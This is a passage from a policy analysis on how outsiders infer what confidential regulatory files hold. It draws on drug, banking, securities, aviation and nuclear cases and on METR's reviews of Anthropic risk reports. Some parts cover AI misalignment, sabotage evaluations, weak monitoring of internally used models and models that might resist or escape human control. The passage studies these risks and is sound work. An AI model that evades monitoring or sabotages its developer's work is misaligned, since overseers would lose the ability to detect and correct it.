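Here *Δ*, the most that one incident can change the count, is 1. Small errors are the most common, and errors in either direction are equally likely. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is *b* times the square root of 2, or about 1.4 when *ε* is 1, which is large compared with a true count of 3. The table gives the chance of each published figure, rounded to a whole number.

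| Published figure | If the true count is 0 | If it is 2 | If it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 70% | 11% | 4% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 39% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% | 19% |
| 5 or more | 1% | 4% | 11% |

A true count of 3 would be published as 3 only 39 percent of the time, and would be off by two or more 22 percent of the time. Legislators might see a count of zero for a year with three grave incidents, or a count of one for a year with none. The Office would have to explain in advance that its figures were deliberately inexact, or the first such error to become public would look like a cover-up.

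The noise hides a single incident well, since a published count of 3 is only about twice as likely if the true count is 3 as if it is 2. It hides several incidents together much less well, because a published 3 is about 15 times as likely if the true count is 3 as if it is 0. A foreign observer could therefore still learn that the year had probably been bad.

The protection weakens if the Office publishes several noisy figures about the same incidents. If two breakdowns include the same incident and each uses *ε* = 1, together they allow a likelihood ratio of up to 7.4. If the Office published the same total every month with fresh noise, an observer could average the figures and remove most of the noise. Written descriptions would reveal even more, because noise in the total doesn't disguise an incident that readers can recognize from its description.

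The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues found that it defeated their attack and kept the figures accurate enough for redrawing voting districts, while suppression and heavier swapping failed at one or the other. Most of the team had worked for the Bureau and so had a stake in the new system, but they were also admitting that its previous one had failed. The Bureau had an advantage that California lacks, because an error of one or two people hardly matters in a district with thousands of residents.

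California would have to add more noise to protect companies as well as individual incidents. With *ε* at 1, the noise limits what outsiders can learn about one report, but a developer might file three in a year. To hide whether that developer had filed at all, the Office would have to set *Δ* at 3, which raises the standard deviation to about 4.2. A true count of three would then come out as zero or less about one time in five.

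## Studies in which the confidential file was later opened

Outsiders will have no way to check California's first count against the reports behind it. Most of what a foreign ministry might infer about an AI filing can't be checked either, so an analyst could make such estimates for years without learning how accurate they were. In drug regulation, banking, securities and aviation, however, someone has later opened the confidential files and compared them with what outsiders saw or guessed at the time. Since March 2026, there have been a few such comparisons in AI as well.

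### Drug refusals

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turns down a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. Until recently the letter stayed confidential and the FDA normally said nothing, so investors, doctors and foreign regulators had to rely on what the company announced. Peter Lurie and colleagues, several of them FDA staff, could read the letters as well as the companies' press releases. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015) covers the 61 applications that first received such a letter from the agency's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers split each letter and press release into separate statements and looked for matches.

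The 61 letters contained 687 statements of a problem, about 11 each. Companies' press releases matched 93 of them, or 14 percent, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The share was barely higher for the most important subjects, at 16 percent for statements about whether the drug worked and 15 percent for those about its safety. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) adds that companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, or 18 percent. For another 13, the release matched nothing in the letter.

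These figures allow a likelihood ratio to be calculated from data instead of invented. In 32 of the 61 letters, the FDA asked for a new clinical trial, and 19 of those 32 companies said so. An outsider who knew only that the FDA had refused a drug should have put the chance of such a demand at 52 percent. If the company didn't mention one, the chance fell to 13 in 42, or 31 percent, assuming no company invented a demand. Silence was informative here because most companies that received the demand disclosed it. A new trial can take years, and investors would eventually notice.

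The most serious finding in the letters, a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, was one of the hardest to infer from a company's silence. Seven letters reported it, and only one of the seven companies mentioned it. An outsider who read an announcement with no reference to deaths should therefore have lowered the estimated probability of such a finding only from 11.5 percent to 10 percent.

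Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, treated the study as a step in an FDA campaign to release the letters, so its FDA authors may have wanted company announcements to look bad. Matching statements involves judgment, but only a great deal of bias could turn faithful announcements into a 14 percent match. Readers also could not check the letters themselves because, as Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise*, no company had published one.

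A later study found that outsiders often didn't know even that a letter existed. The FDA can refuse to review an application that is too incomplete or deficient. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 of these refusals and found that applicants had disclosed only 16 of them, and only 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons (5 percent). Most of the reasons were scientific, so the companies were withholding more than paperwork problems.

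The two studies differ most in how often outsiders could learn that a letter existed. Companies made some announcement about 82 percent of the letters refusing to approve a drug and 16 percent of the letters refusing to review an application. This is probably because the date of an approval decision is known in advance. The FDA works to a target date, companies usually tell investors what it is, and a company that says nothing when the date passes will be asked about the decision. Far fewer people watch for the earlier decision on whether to review an application. The applicants may also have differed, since a privately owned company has no public shareholders to inform. If the known date is the main reason, outsiders should find it easier to establish that California's scheduled internal-use summaries exist than that an incident report does.

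In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters about drugs it had since approved. Anyone who used them to learn what a typical letter contains would therefore have seen mostly problems that companies managed to fix. In September it released 89 more, about drugs it had not approved, and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them. Foreign drug regulators can now compare any company's announcement with the letter itself, but no such archive exists for AI.

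### Bank ratings and stress tests

American bank examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, which at the time of the research covered capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Berger and Davies (1994), in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, used share prices to test whether the examiners' conclusions leaked out. They measured how far each bank's share price departed from what market movements would predict, before and after an examination, and compared these departures with changes in the rating.

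An examination can move a bank's share price by reassuring investors that the accounts are honest, by suggesting that supervisors will force the bank to be more careful, or by uncovering something investors did not know. Berger and Davies found little sign of the first two effects but a substantial effect of the third when examiners downgraded a bank. In the version published in 1998, share prices moved before upgrades but after downgrades. Managers have good reason to share good news before the examiners arrive, but bad news seems to have come out only after examiners had recorded it.

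Investors probably learned of the downgrades through the banks' own accounts. Berger and Davies found evidence that some of the information reached the market through quarterly financial statements. An examiner who thinks a loan will go bad can press the bank to record the loss, which then appears in the next published figures without anyone breaking the confidentiality rule. An analyst following an AI developer could look for something similar in the safety documents the developer publishes after a regulator has questioned it, such as a new safeguard or a lower estimate of how well an old one works. But these documents could take months to appear, and developers don't publish them in a standard form.

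The stress tests of 2009 allow a more exact comparison, because the supervisors later published their findings. They examined the 19 largest American bank holding companies, which held about two thirds of the country's bank assets. They projected each bank's losses in a severe recession and calculated whether its remaining capital would meet a required standard. Ten banks had a shortfall, or "capital gap", ranging from $0.6 billion to $33.9 billion.

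Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, asked how much of this investors already knew. They studied the 18 banks with traded shares, nine of which had a gap. They used prices from the year before the crisis to estimate how each bank's shares normally moved with the market, then measured departures from that pattern over three-day periods around the main announcements.

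The most useful period came more than two months before the results. Between 23 and 25 February, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke indicated that the government would not use the tests to nationalize banks, and the Treasury explained its terms for supplying capital. This was good news only for banks that would fall short. Shares in the nine banks that turned out to have capital gaps rose sharply, while shares in the other nine barely moved. The cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt against default also fell by 29 to 45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to the stronger banks. If investors had been unable to tell the two groups apart, both should have reacted similarly.

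When the results came out on 7 May, investors learned something about the size of the banks' gaps. The total shortfall was $75 billion, below the usual forecasts of $100 billion to $200 billion, and shares in the weaker banks rose. Within that group, banks whose gaps were large compared with what investors had expected did worse. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) reached the same conclusion in the published version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, that the market had largely worked out which banks had gaps but learned from the supervisors how big they were.

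This evidence comes from 18 banks in one crisis, and Peristiani and colleagues measured investors' expectations only indirectly, by inferring them from price movements in February. When they left expectations out, the published gaps explained almost none of the price changes in May, and they could have concluded that the stress test was uninformative. With expectations included, their model explained at least 62 percent of the variation. A ministry that wants to know how well it reads AI regulators would have the same problem if nobody could remember what its analysts had expected to find in a file, so it should record their estimates before the file is opened.

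Investors could also use the detailed accounts that banks publish four times a year, and the supervisors' projections started from much the same loans and losses. Investors could therefore make a good guess about which banks were weak without interpreting the supervisors' behaviour, so the study shows how well outsiders can judge a company's condition from public data more than how well they can interpret a regulator's actions.

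### Securities investigations

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tries to keep its investigations secret, and companies do not have to disclose them. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes* (2020), only the SEC's staff, the company's senior managers and its outside lawyers know about an active investigation of a company. For *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2021), Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues obtained records of closed investigations that the public had never seen.

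*Undisclosed Investigations*, from the Foster School of Business, reports that companies initially disclosed only 19 percent of the nearly 13,000 investigations in the records, which closed between 2000 and the late 2010s. A company's silence was therefore poor evidence that it was not under investigation. An investor who thought there was a 10 percent chance of an investigation should have lowered that estimate only to about 8 percent if the company disclosed nothing.

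Blackburne and colleagues also looked at whether executives and other insiders traded differently once an investigation had started. They found no sign of unusual trading at the average company that did not disclose the investigation. But insiders sold heavily at the companies where the investigation later had the worst outcomes, such as a correction of the published accounts. American insiders must report their trades publicly within days, so an outsider could have seen these sales at the time.

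This is an exception to the pattern in the drug and bank studies. Insiders' visible trades barely helped outsiders detect an ordinary investigation, but gave them some help in detecting a disastrous one. The insiders had money at stake and probably knew how bad the facts were, which is why their behaviour varied with severity. A regulator's staff have no comparable stake, and AI safety researchers do not have to publish anything when they lose confidence in their employer's models. Resignations are the nearest equivalent, but people also resign for other reasons.

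A better way for outsiders to detect an investigation was to request the records and read the refusal. The Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold documents whose release could interfere with law enforcement. If the SEC cites that ground for one company and says it has no relevant records for another, the requester learns a good deal about whether each is under investigation. Coleman, Merkley, Miller and Pacelli (2021), in *Does the Freedom of Information Act Foil the Securities and Exchange Commission's Intent to Keep Investigations Confidential?*, found that outsiders could use such refusals to identify companies under investigation.

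The reason the SEC gives for refusing a records request can be strong evidence that an investigation exists without indicating how serious it is. If 5 percent of companies are under investigation, and the SEC cites law enforcement in 80 percent of its replies about those companies but only 2 percent of its replies about others, then a refusal on that ground raises the estimated probability of an investigation from 5 percent to 68 percent. But the SEC can cite the same exemption for a late form and for a huge fraud, so the requester still can't tell which one the file describes.

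California's records law may allow the same test. Incident reports are exempt from release, but an agency can cite the exemption only if it has something to withhold or has decided to give everyone the same answer. If the Office of Emergency Services told a requester that one developer's incident reports were exempt and that it had none from another, it would reveal what Jonathan Snow avoided saying at the August hearing. An analyst should compare replies about several developers before concluding anything, because a cautious official may cite the exemption every time.

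### The Boeing 737 MAX

Foreign governments were the observers in the Boeing 737 MAX case. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in an emergency directive that a wrong reading from a single sensor could make the plane repeatedly push its nose down, and that the crew might lose control and hit the ground. Airlines had three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual.

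In the directive, the FAA was open about the subject and the worst possible outcome, but it did not name the software responsible, known as MCAS, or estimate how likely another crash was. It called the directive an interim measure, which suggests that it expected to need a better solution than new instructions.

In early December, FAA staff estimated in an internal analysis that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software as it was. The FAA did not publish the figure, and the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The US House transportation committee made the analysis public at a hearing a year later, in December 2019.

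The estimate's headline figure covered several decades and a future fleet of thousands of aircraft, but fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019. The expected number of crashes in the few months before a software fix was therefore far smaller, which helps explain why officials thought they could wait. The analysis also assumed that nearly all crews would handle the fault correctly after reading the November instructions, which proved too optimistic.

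Between the directive and the second crash, no major foreign regulator grounded the aircraft, and they had little evidence to act on. The FAA's public conduct from December to early March was about equally likely whether the agency considered the November instructions adequate or was privately worried and waiting for new software. The AI Office's private dialogues could put foreign observers in the same position if a developer was repairing a serious fault with the Office's knowledge.

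An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded the model the next day. China's aviation regulator said that it had no tolerance for safety hazards, and that this aircraft and the one in an earlier 737 MAX crash were both new and had both crashed soon after take-off. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had found no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the model on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data on the flight path.

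China was right about the aircraft, but there is no sign that it had worked out what was in the FAA's file. It grounded the aircraft in response to the second crash, which was public. Governments friendly to Washington did the same within about a day, so politics isn't needed to explain the decision. The trade dispute with the United States may still have made it easier, as some commentators suspected.

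On 11 March, the FAA had issued a notice to foreign authorities that contained a better clue. In it, the agency mainly defended the aircraft's airworthiness, but also said it would require changes to the flight control software no later than April. A regulator about to order a redesign has presumably found the existing design unacceptable in the long run, so the notice was good evidence of what the FAA thought about adequacy. However, it came only after the second crash, when most governments were already deciding what to do on the basis of the crashes themselves.

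### Anthropic's risk reports

In AI, the closest equivalent to an opened file is a company document that an outside evaluator read in full while the public saw an edited version. Anthropic publishes risk reports with some passages removed and has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read more complete versions. These reports are not regulatory filings, but they cover much the same ground as a developer's confidential summaries for California. METR's reviews show how much a public safety document can differ from the fuller version.

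The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. An appendix describes how the company monitors the models its own staff use and the limitations of that monitoring. The report also discusses a "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5, so outsiders could learn that Anthropic had assessed another model, but not what it was.

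Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did.

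A foreign analyst with only the public version would therefore have been about right on the overall level of risk, at least according to METR, but partly wrong about the reason for it. The reason matters for forecasting because risk kept low by good monitoring may stay low as models improve, while risk that is low because the models can't yet do much harm could rise with the next release.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of it, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's opinion of examples that remain secret.

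In November METR published two documents about a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research so much that no one can manage the risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible.

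Both statements can be true, and Anthropic did not misreport its best guess. But a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If a safety threshold lies near a round number, a statement that a company is below it does not show by how much.

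METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. It may have had an equally good reason for leaving the monitoring examples out of its public August report, since an example of failed monitoring could help someone evade it. Secrecy for these commercial and security reasons tends to remove the best evidence of rapid progress and weak safeguards, respectively. The public record is therefore likely to make a developer look slower and safer than the full file does, even if nobody intended to mislead.

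The full file is not always more alarming. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work, and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on automated research and found that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and, in summarizing it, had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, largely because of later evidence such as its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. In this case, outsiders' evidence supported the conclusion better than the report's evidence did.

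### What the cases have in common

Outsiders usually did better at finding out whether something existed than at judging how bad it was. The table compares the evidence.

| Case | What outsiders could often tell | What they mostly missed |
|---|---|---|
| 61 complete response letters, 2008–2013 | That the FDA had responded (companies made an announcement about 50) | 86% of the problems, and six of seven reports of higher death rates |
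| 103 refusals to review a drug application | Very little (applicants disclosed 16) | 95% of the reasons |
| Secret bank ratings | Good news, often in advance | Bad news, until after the examination |
| 18 banks in the 2009 stress tests | Which banks had a capital gap | The size of the gap |
| Nearly 13,000 SEC investigations | Existence in 19% of cases, and in more through refused records requests | Severity, except where insiders sold heavily |
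| 737 MAX, November 2018 to March 2019 | The fault, and that it could cause a crash | The estimate of about 15 more crashes |
| METR's four reviews of Anthropic's reports, 2026 | That the overall risk was probably low | In the autumn reviews, weaker monitoring and a narrow margin below a threshold |

Outsiders could easily infer that a confidential file existed only when circumstances exposed it, as when investors were waiting for a drug decision, the government had announced the stress tests, or a records request required a reply. In other cases, such as refusals to review an application and most SEC investigations, they usually did not know that there was a file. An AI incident report belongs with this second group unless the incident is already public.

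Severity was harder to infer because the people who described a file in public had a reason to leave out details that showed how serious the matter was. A company could admit a refusal without mentioning deaths, and the FAA could warn of a fault without giving the odds. These omissions rarely involved a false statement, so a ministry that looks for lies in official language will miss most of the differences between the public account and the file. It would do better to ask which number or margin an honest speaker would find awkward to include.

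The files were opened for different reasons, which affects how much weight each case deserves. Lurie and colleagues studied every initial refusal in their period, and Blackburne and colleagues had a very large set of closed investigations, so neither study selected for scandals. Congress opened the 737 MAX file because two aircraft had crashed. Many other FAA risk estimates must have stayed closed because nothing went wrong, and foreign regulators were probably right to trust the agency in those cases. Anthropic invited METR to review its reports, and a company with a worse gap between its public and private versions might not have invited a review.

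### Why AI may be different

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and regulators have had their new powers for only months. A few opened files would provide little evidence of how accurate outsiders' inferences are. If an auditor opened four AI filings and all of them matched what outsiders had inferred, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 53 percent, since at that rate four matches would occur one time in 20. With 61 matches and no mismatches, the upper limit would be about 5 percent. The four METR reviews aren't four independent cases, because one evaluator wrote them all about one developer.

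AI also lacks a market price for safety. Investors lose money when a bank is weaker than they thought, so bank share prices combined thousands of guesses about the same thing supervisors were measuring, the bank's strength, and researchers could look those prices up later. A listed AI developer's share price would not measure safety in the same way. News that a model can break into well-defended computers might frighten investors, or it might convince them that the company is ahead of its competitors. So a price rise after a regulator's announcement would not show that traders thought the model was safe.

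The AI filing may also be less definite. A capital gap is calculated under published rules, and a demand for a new drug trial is either in the letter or not. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely more capable AI systems are to resist or escape human control. Companies report alignment test results, but it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests. METR and Anthropic read the same internal report in 2026 and agreed that the risk was low, but disagreed about how well the report established it. A ministry that obtained a confidential AI filing might have to decide whose reading to believe, a problem investors did not have when the supervisors published a gap of $33.9 billion.

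## How regulators could shape their signals deliberately

Almost everything foreign observers could infer from AI regulators' conduct in 2026 was a by-product of other work. Commission spokespeople were answering journalists, Bonta was pursuing OpenAI, and Lutnick was restricting exports. None of them was mainly trying to tell another government how good a developer's safeguards were. A regulator that wanted to do that credibly would need to *commit* in advance to a rule for what it will publish in each case.

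### Reassuring a rival with a rule

Economists call the design of such rules Bayesian persuasion, after *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In the paper's example, a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and only 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of the investigation, but can design it to get convictions in 60 percent of cases. The judge knows this design and still has no reason to rule differently.

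An AI regulator could try something similar on a rival state. Suppose the rival will hold back from an unwelcome step, such as rushing out a competing model, only if it is at least 80 percent sure that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Before the regulator sends any signal, the rival is 60 percent sure. The regulator has read the filing and knows whether the safeguards are adequate, but it wants the rival to hold back either way.

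If the regulator always discloses the truth, the rival holds back 60 percent of the time. Now suppose the regulator commits to saying "adequate" in every adequate case and in 37.5 percent of the others. Out of 100 cases, 60 are adequate and 40 are not, and 37.5 percent of 40 is 15. The rival therefore hears "adequate" 75 times, and the statement is true in 60 of them:

*60 ÷ (60 + 15) = 0.80*

Hearing "adequate" makes the rival 80 percent confident, which is just enough for it to hold back, so it does so in 75 of 100 cases. In the other 25, the regulator truthfully says "inadequate". The regulator can't say "adequate" in more than 37.5 percent of the inadequate cases, because the rival's confidence would then fall below 80 percent.

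| Regulator's rule | Times "adequate" is true, per 100 cases | Times it is false | Rival's confidence on hearing it | Cases in which the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | – | – | – | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60 |
| Committed rule | 60 | 15 | 80% | 75 |
| Always say "adequate" | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 |

A regulator can shape its signals without lying. It could adopt a lenient test that every adequate developer passes and 37.5 percent of inadequate ones also pass, under a law that requires it to publish the result. China's pass marks, which some weak models can meet, may have a similar effect.

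The scheme fails unless the regulator is committed to its rule. A regulator reviewing an inadequate file would always prefer to say "adequate", whatever the rule required, and the rival knows this. If the regulator does so every time, the word carries no information and the rival never holds back. Passing half of the inadequate files would also ruin the scheme, because it would lower the rival's confidence to 75 percent. The rival couldn't detect this cheating from any single case, because the rule allows some false reassurance.

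Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or hide a result once it is known. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) relaxes this assumption. It identifies a condition under which a sender who runs tests in private and chooses which results to reveal does as well as one with full commitment power. But that sender can show the test's design along with its outcome, which confidentiality rules would often prevent an AI regulator from doing.

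Political pressure is a more ordinary threat. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study an institution that follows its announced rule only if it withstands pressure from its superiors. If the regulator in the example above always says "adequate" when under pressure, and has a 62.5 percent chance of being independent, it can still reach the 80 percent mark, but only by always telling the truth when it is independent. Below 62.5 percent, "adequate" never reassures the rival. A small loss of independence can therefore reduce the cases in which the regulator reassures the rival from 75 in 100 to none.

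The listener sometimes gains from this mistrust. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader commissions a central bank report to attract investment from a firm. When the probability that the bank is independent falls from 1 to 2/3, the leader must commission a more informative report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

A rival that learns the rule has good reason to object to it. By demanding 80 percent confidence, the rival acts as if wrongly holding back hurts it four times as much as rightly holding back helps. If those outcomes score −4 and +1, full disclosure gives the rival 60 points over 100 cases. Under the committed rule, it gains 60 points and loses 60. That leaves it no better off than with no statement at all, so the regulator keeps the whole benefit of the information.

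The rival could respond by announcing that it would hold back only at 90 percent confidence. If the announcement were convincing, the regulator would have to cut its false reassurances from 15 cases to about 7, and the rival would come out 33 points ahead. The regulator would still prefer this to full disclosure, because the rival would hold back in 67 cases instead of 60.

A regulator also can't be sure where the rival's threshold lies. If it is 85 percent, a rule designed for 80 percent never reassures the rival. If it is 80 percent or lower, the rule reassures the rival 75 percent of the time. Full disclosure does so 60 percent of the time whatever the threshold, so the rule is better on average only if the regulator is more than 80 percent sure that the threshold is no higher than 80 percent. An AI regulator is unlikely to know that much about a foreign cabinet's thinking, so full disclosure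 looks like the better policy even for a regulator that cares only about the rival's reaction.

### Rules for acting and speaking

Even a regulator that doesn't want to mislead anyone needs outsiders to know its rule and believe that it follows it. It can use six tools, which reveal quite different things. The table assumes that the regulator keeps to its rule.

| Tool | Existence | Subject | Severity | Adequacy |
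|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds for action | Yes, once it acts | If the threshold is specific to a topic | Above or below a line | Little |
| Scheduled statements | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixed wording | Usually implied | Which models it covers | Little | Yes, in broad classes |
| Uniform refusal to confirm or deny | No | No | No | No |
| Reasoned orders with redactions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
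| Outside assessors who may publish | Sometimes | Yes | Often | The assessor's view, not the regulator's |

A published threshold for action would make a regulator's silence informative. If the AI Office announced that it would open a full evaluation whenever a provider reported losing control of a model, a year without evaluations would be reassuring. In the earlier example of a regulator that acts on 95 percent of grave filings, silence cut the estimated chance of a grave incident from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. The Office would lose discretion, though, and would have to spend months of scarce staff time on any case that crossed the threshold, including ones it could have settled with a phone call.

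Developers could game the threshold by describing incidents as falling just short of it. If they did this with 30 percent of grave incidents, and the regulator treated those reports like ordinary ones, the estimate after silence would be 3.6 percent, six times higher than without the gaming.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, by Leitner and Williams, considers a related question, whether regulators should reveal the models they use to test banks. Banks game a test they can see, but a hidden test may lead them to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. Some disclosure can be best, for example when capital shortfalls aren't very costly. A failure of AI safeguards could do great harm, which is a reason for an AI regulator to keep its test questions secret. It could still publish how bad a result has to be before it acts.

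Scheduled statements address the problem Dye identified, which is that outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. On the first of each month, California's Office of Emergency Services could state whether it had received a critical safety incident report since its last statement. This would reveal whether a report existed, and because the date is fixed, the timing would reveal nothing more. The main drawback is that the Office might have to confirm a report while the developer was still repairing the fault. A fixed delay of, say, 90 days would reduce this risk, provided it also applied to months without a report. With so few developers, even a bare "yes" could point to one company, and adding noise or reporting ranges, as statistical agencies do, would make the answer less clear.

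A developer could easily keep a report out of a particular statement. If it discovered an incident on 20 January, it would have until 4 February to file, so it could wait until after the Office had truthfully reported "none" on 1 February. Outsiders would then hear of the filing on 1 March, 40 days after the discovery. The Office could also keep a document out of a statement by classifying it as a "preliminary notice" rather than a report. To prevent this, the rule would have to count documents when they arrive, before anyone classifies them.

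### Fixed wording and the IAEA's conclusions

Nuclear inspection offers the best working model of fixed wording. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each year it publishes a conclusion for each state or group of states in standard phrases, but keeps most of the underlying inspection material confidential. For 2024 it applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states and drew conclusions for 175.

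| IAEA conclusion for 2024 | States | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 75 | Covers undeclared as well as declared material |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 92 | For 61 states, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed; the other 31 had not brought into force the protocol that gives it wider access |
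| Material, facilities or other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 | India, Israel and Pakistan, where safeguards cover only specified items |
| Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as agreed | 5 | The nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| No conclusion | 15 | States that still had an outdated protocol |

A foreign ministry can learn a good deal from the choice between "all" and "declared", and that choice doesn't expose the layout of any facility. Governments read the phrases closely. In June 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* counted 75 states with the broader conclusion for 2025 and 63 whose evaluations were still under way.

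A missing conclusion can be strong evidence, but it is easy to misread unless the body that withholds it also gives the reason. The EU noted "with grave concern" that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion about material previously declared at several of Iran's facilities, and the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, used the same phrase. But nobody treated the states with outdated protocols as suspects, because the IAEA had explained that the protocol's text, standardized in 1974, prevented it from drawing a conclusion. Ukraine again missed the broader conclusion because the war kept inspectors from verifying some material, and the EU pointed out that the IAEA had found no indications of a proliferation concern.

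An AI regulator could adopt two phrases of this kind, stating that it had found a developer's safeguards adequate either "for all models, including those used only internally" or "for released models". If it used only the narrower phrase, it would not be accusing the developer of anything, but observers would know that it had not vouched for the developer's most powerful systems. The choice of phrase would be direct evidence of adequacy.

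Using such a phrase would be very demanding, because it is only as reliable as the checking behind it. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024. California's Office can't inspect developers, and the AI Office has few staff to do it. The regulator would also have to be willing to withhold the phrase from a large domestic company and accept the bad publicity. An unwilling regulator could quietly lower the standard while keeping the same words, and outsiders might not notice for years. A developer could also get around the standard by moving risky work to a subsidiary or a type of model that the phrase didn't cover.

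Officials can also undermine fixed wording by speaking more freely elsewhere. In June 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that an IAEA report on Iran gave much less detail about the location of enriched uranium than the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had given in interviews. Once an official says more in interviews than on paper, analysts will study the interviews. An AI regulator that adopted fixed phrases would therefore need its spokespeople to give up remarks like Regnier's about ticking boxes. Confidential reports also leak. In *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein quoted one sent only to member states, in which the IAEA said it could not account for the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

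### Refusing to confirm or deny

A regulator that wants to reveal nothing can refuse to confirm or deny whether any filing exists. If it gives the same answer every time, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 for all four things an observer wants to know.

As the earlier example of the sixth rumour showed, a refusal to comment becomes informative if officials deny false rumours, and more so the more often they do it. Suppose a regulator never denies a true rumour but denies 90 percent of false ones. It then answers "no comment" to every true rumour and to one false rumour in ten, so that answer is ten times as likely when the rumour is true. Hearing it raises an observer's estimate that the rumour is true from 10 percent to 53 percent. If the regulator denies only 20 percent of false rumours, "no comment" is 1.25 times as likely when the rumour is true, and the estimate rises to 12 percent.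 A no-comment policy therefore still works if officials occasionally deny a false rumour, but it fails if they do so routinely.

The Commission would find it hard to adopt this policy now, because in 2026 it confirmed one OpenAI report and denied receiving another. If a spokesperson declined to comment on the next incident, foreign observers would reasonably wonder what had changed. The Commission could avoid this by announcing the new rule in a quiet month, when no one could connect it with a particular case.

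The policy also prevents the regulator from denying a false rumour that is frightening people. Legislators may not accept it, as Bauer-Kahan's question to Snow suggests. Developers can undermine it by announcing their own filings, and they are likely to when doing so makes them look good. Officials can abuse it too, since refusing to comment on a report also hides a regulator's failure to read it.

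### Orders with reasons and marked gaps

The Italian orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek were informative because the Garante gave reasons that others could contradict. An AI regulator could also publish reasoned orders, with dangerous or commercially sensitive passages removed. A foreign observer would normally learn the subject, something about its severity, and the regulator's view of adequacy. The regulator would have to spend staff time on drafting and redaction, accept some risk of exposing a weakness, and be ready to defend each stated reason in court.

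The position and length of a redaction reveal information about the deleted text. If a blacked-out page follows the heading "Protection of model weights", the reader knows the subject and can guess from the length that there was a lot to say. To hide both, the regulator could use the same headings in every order and replace each deleted passage with a marker of one fixed size.

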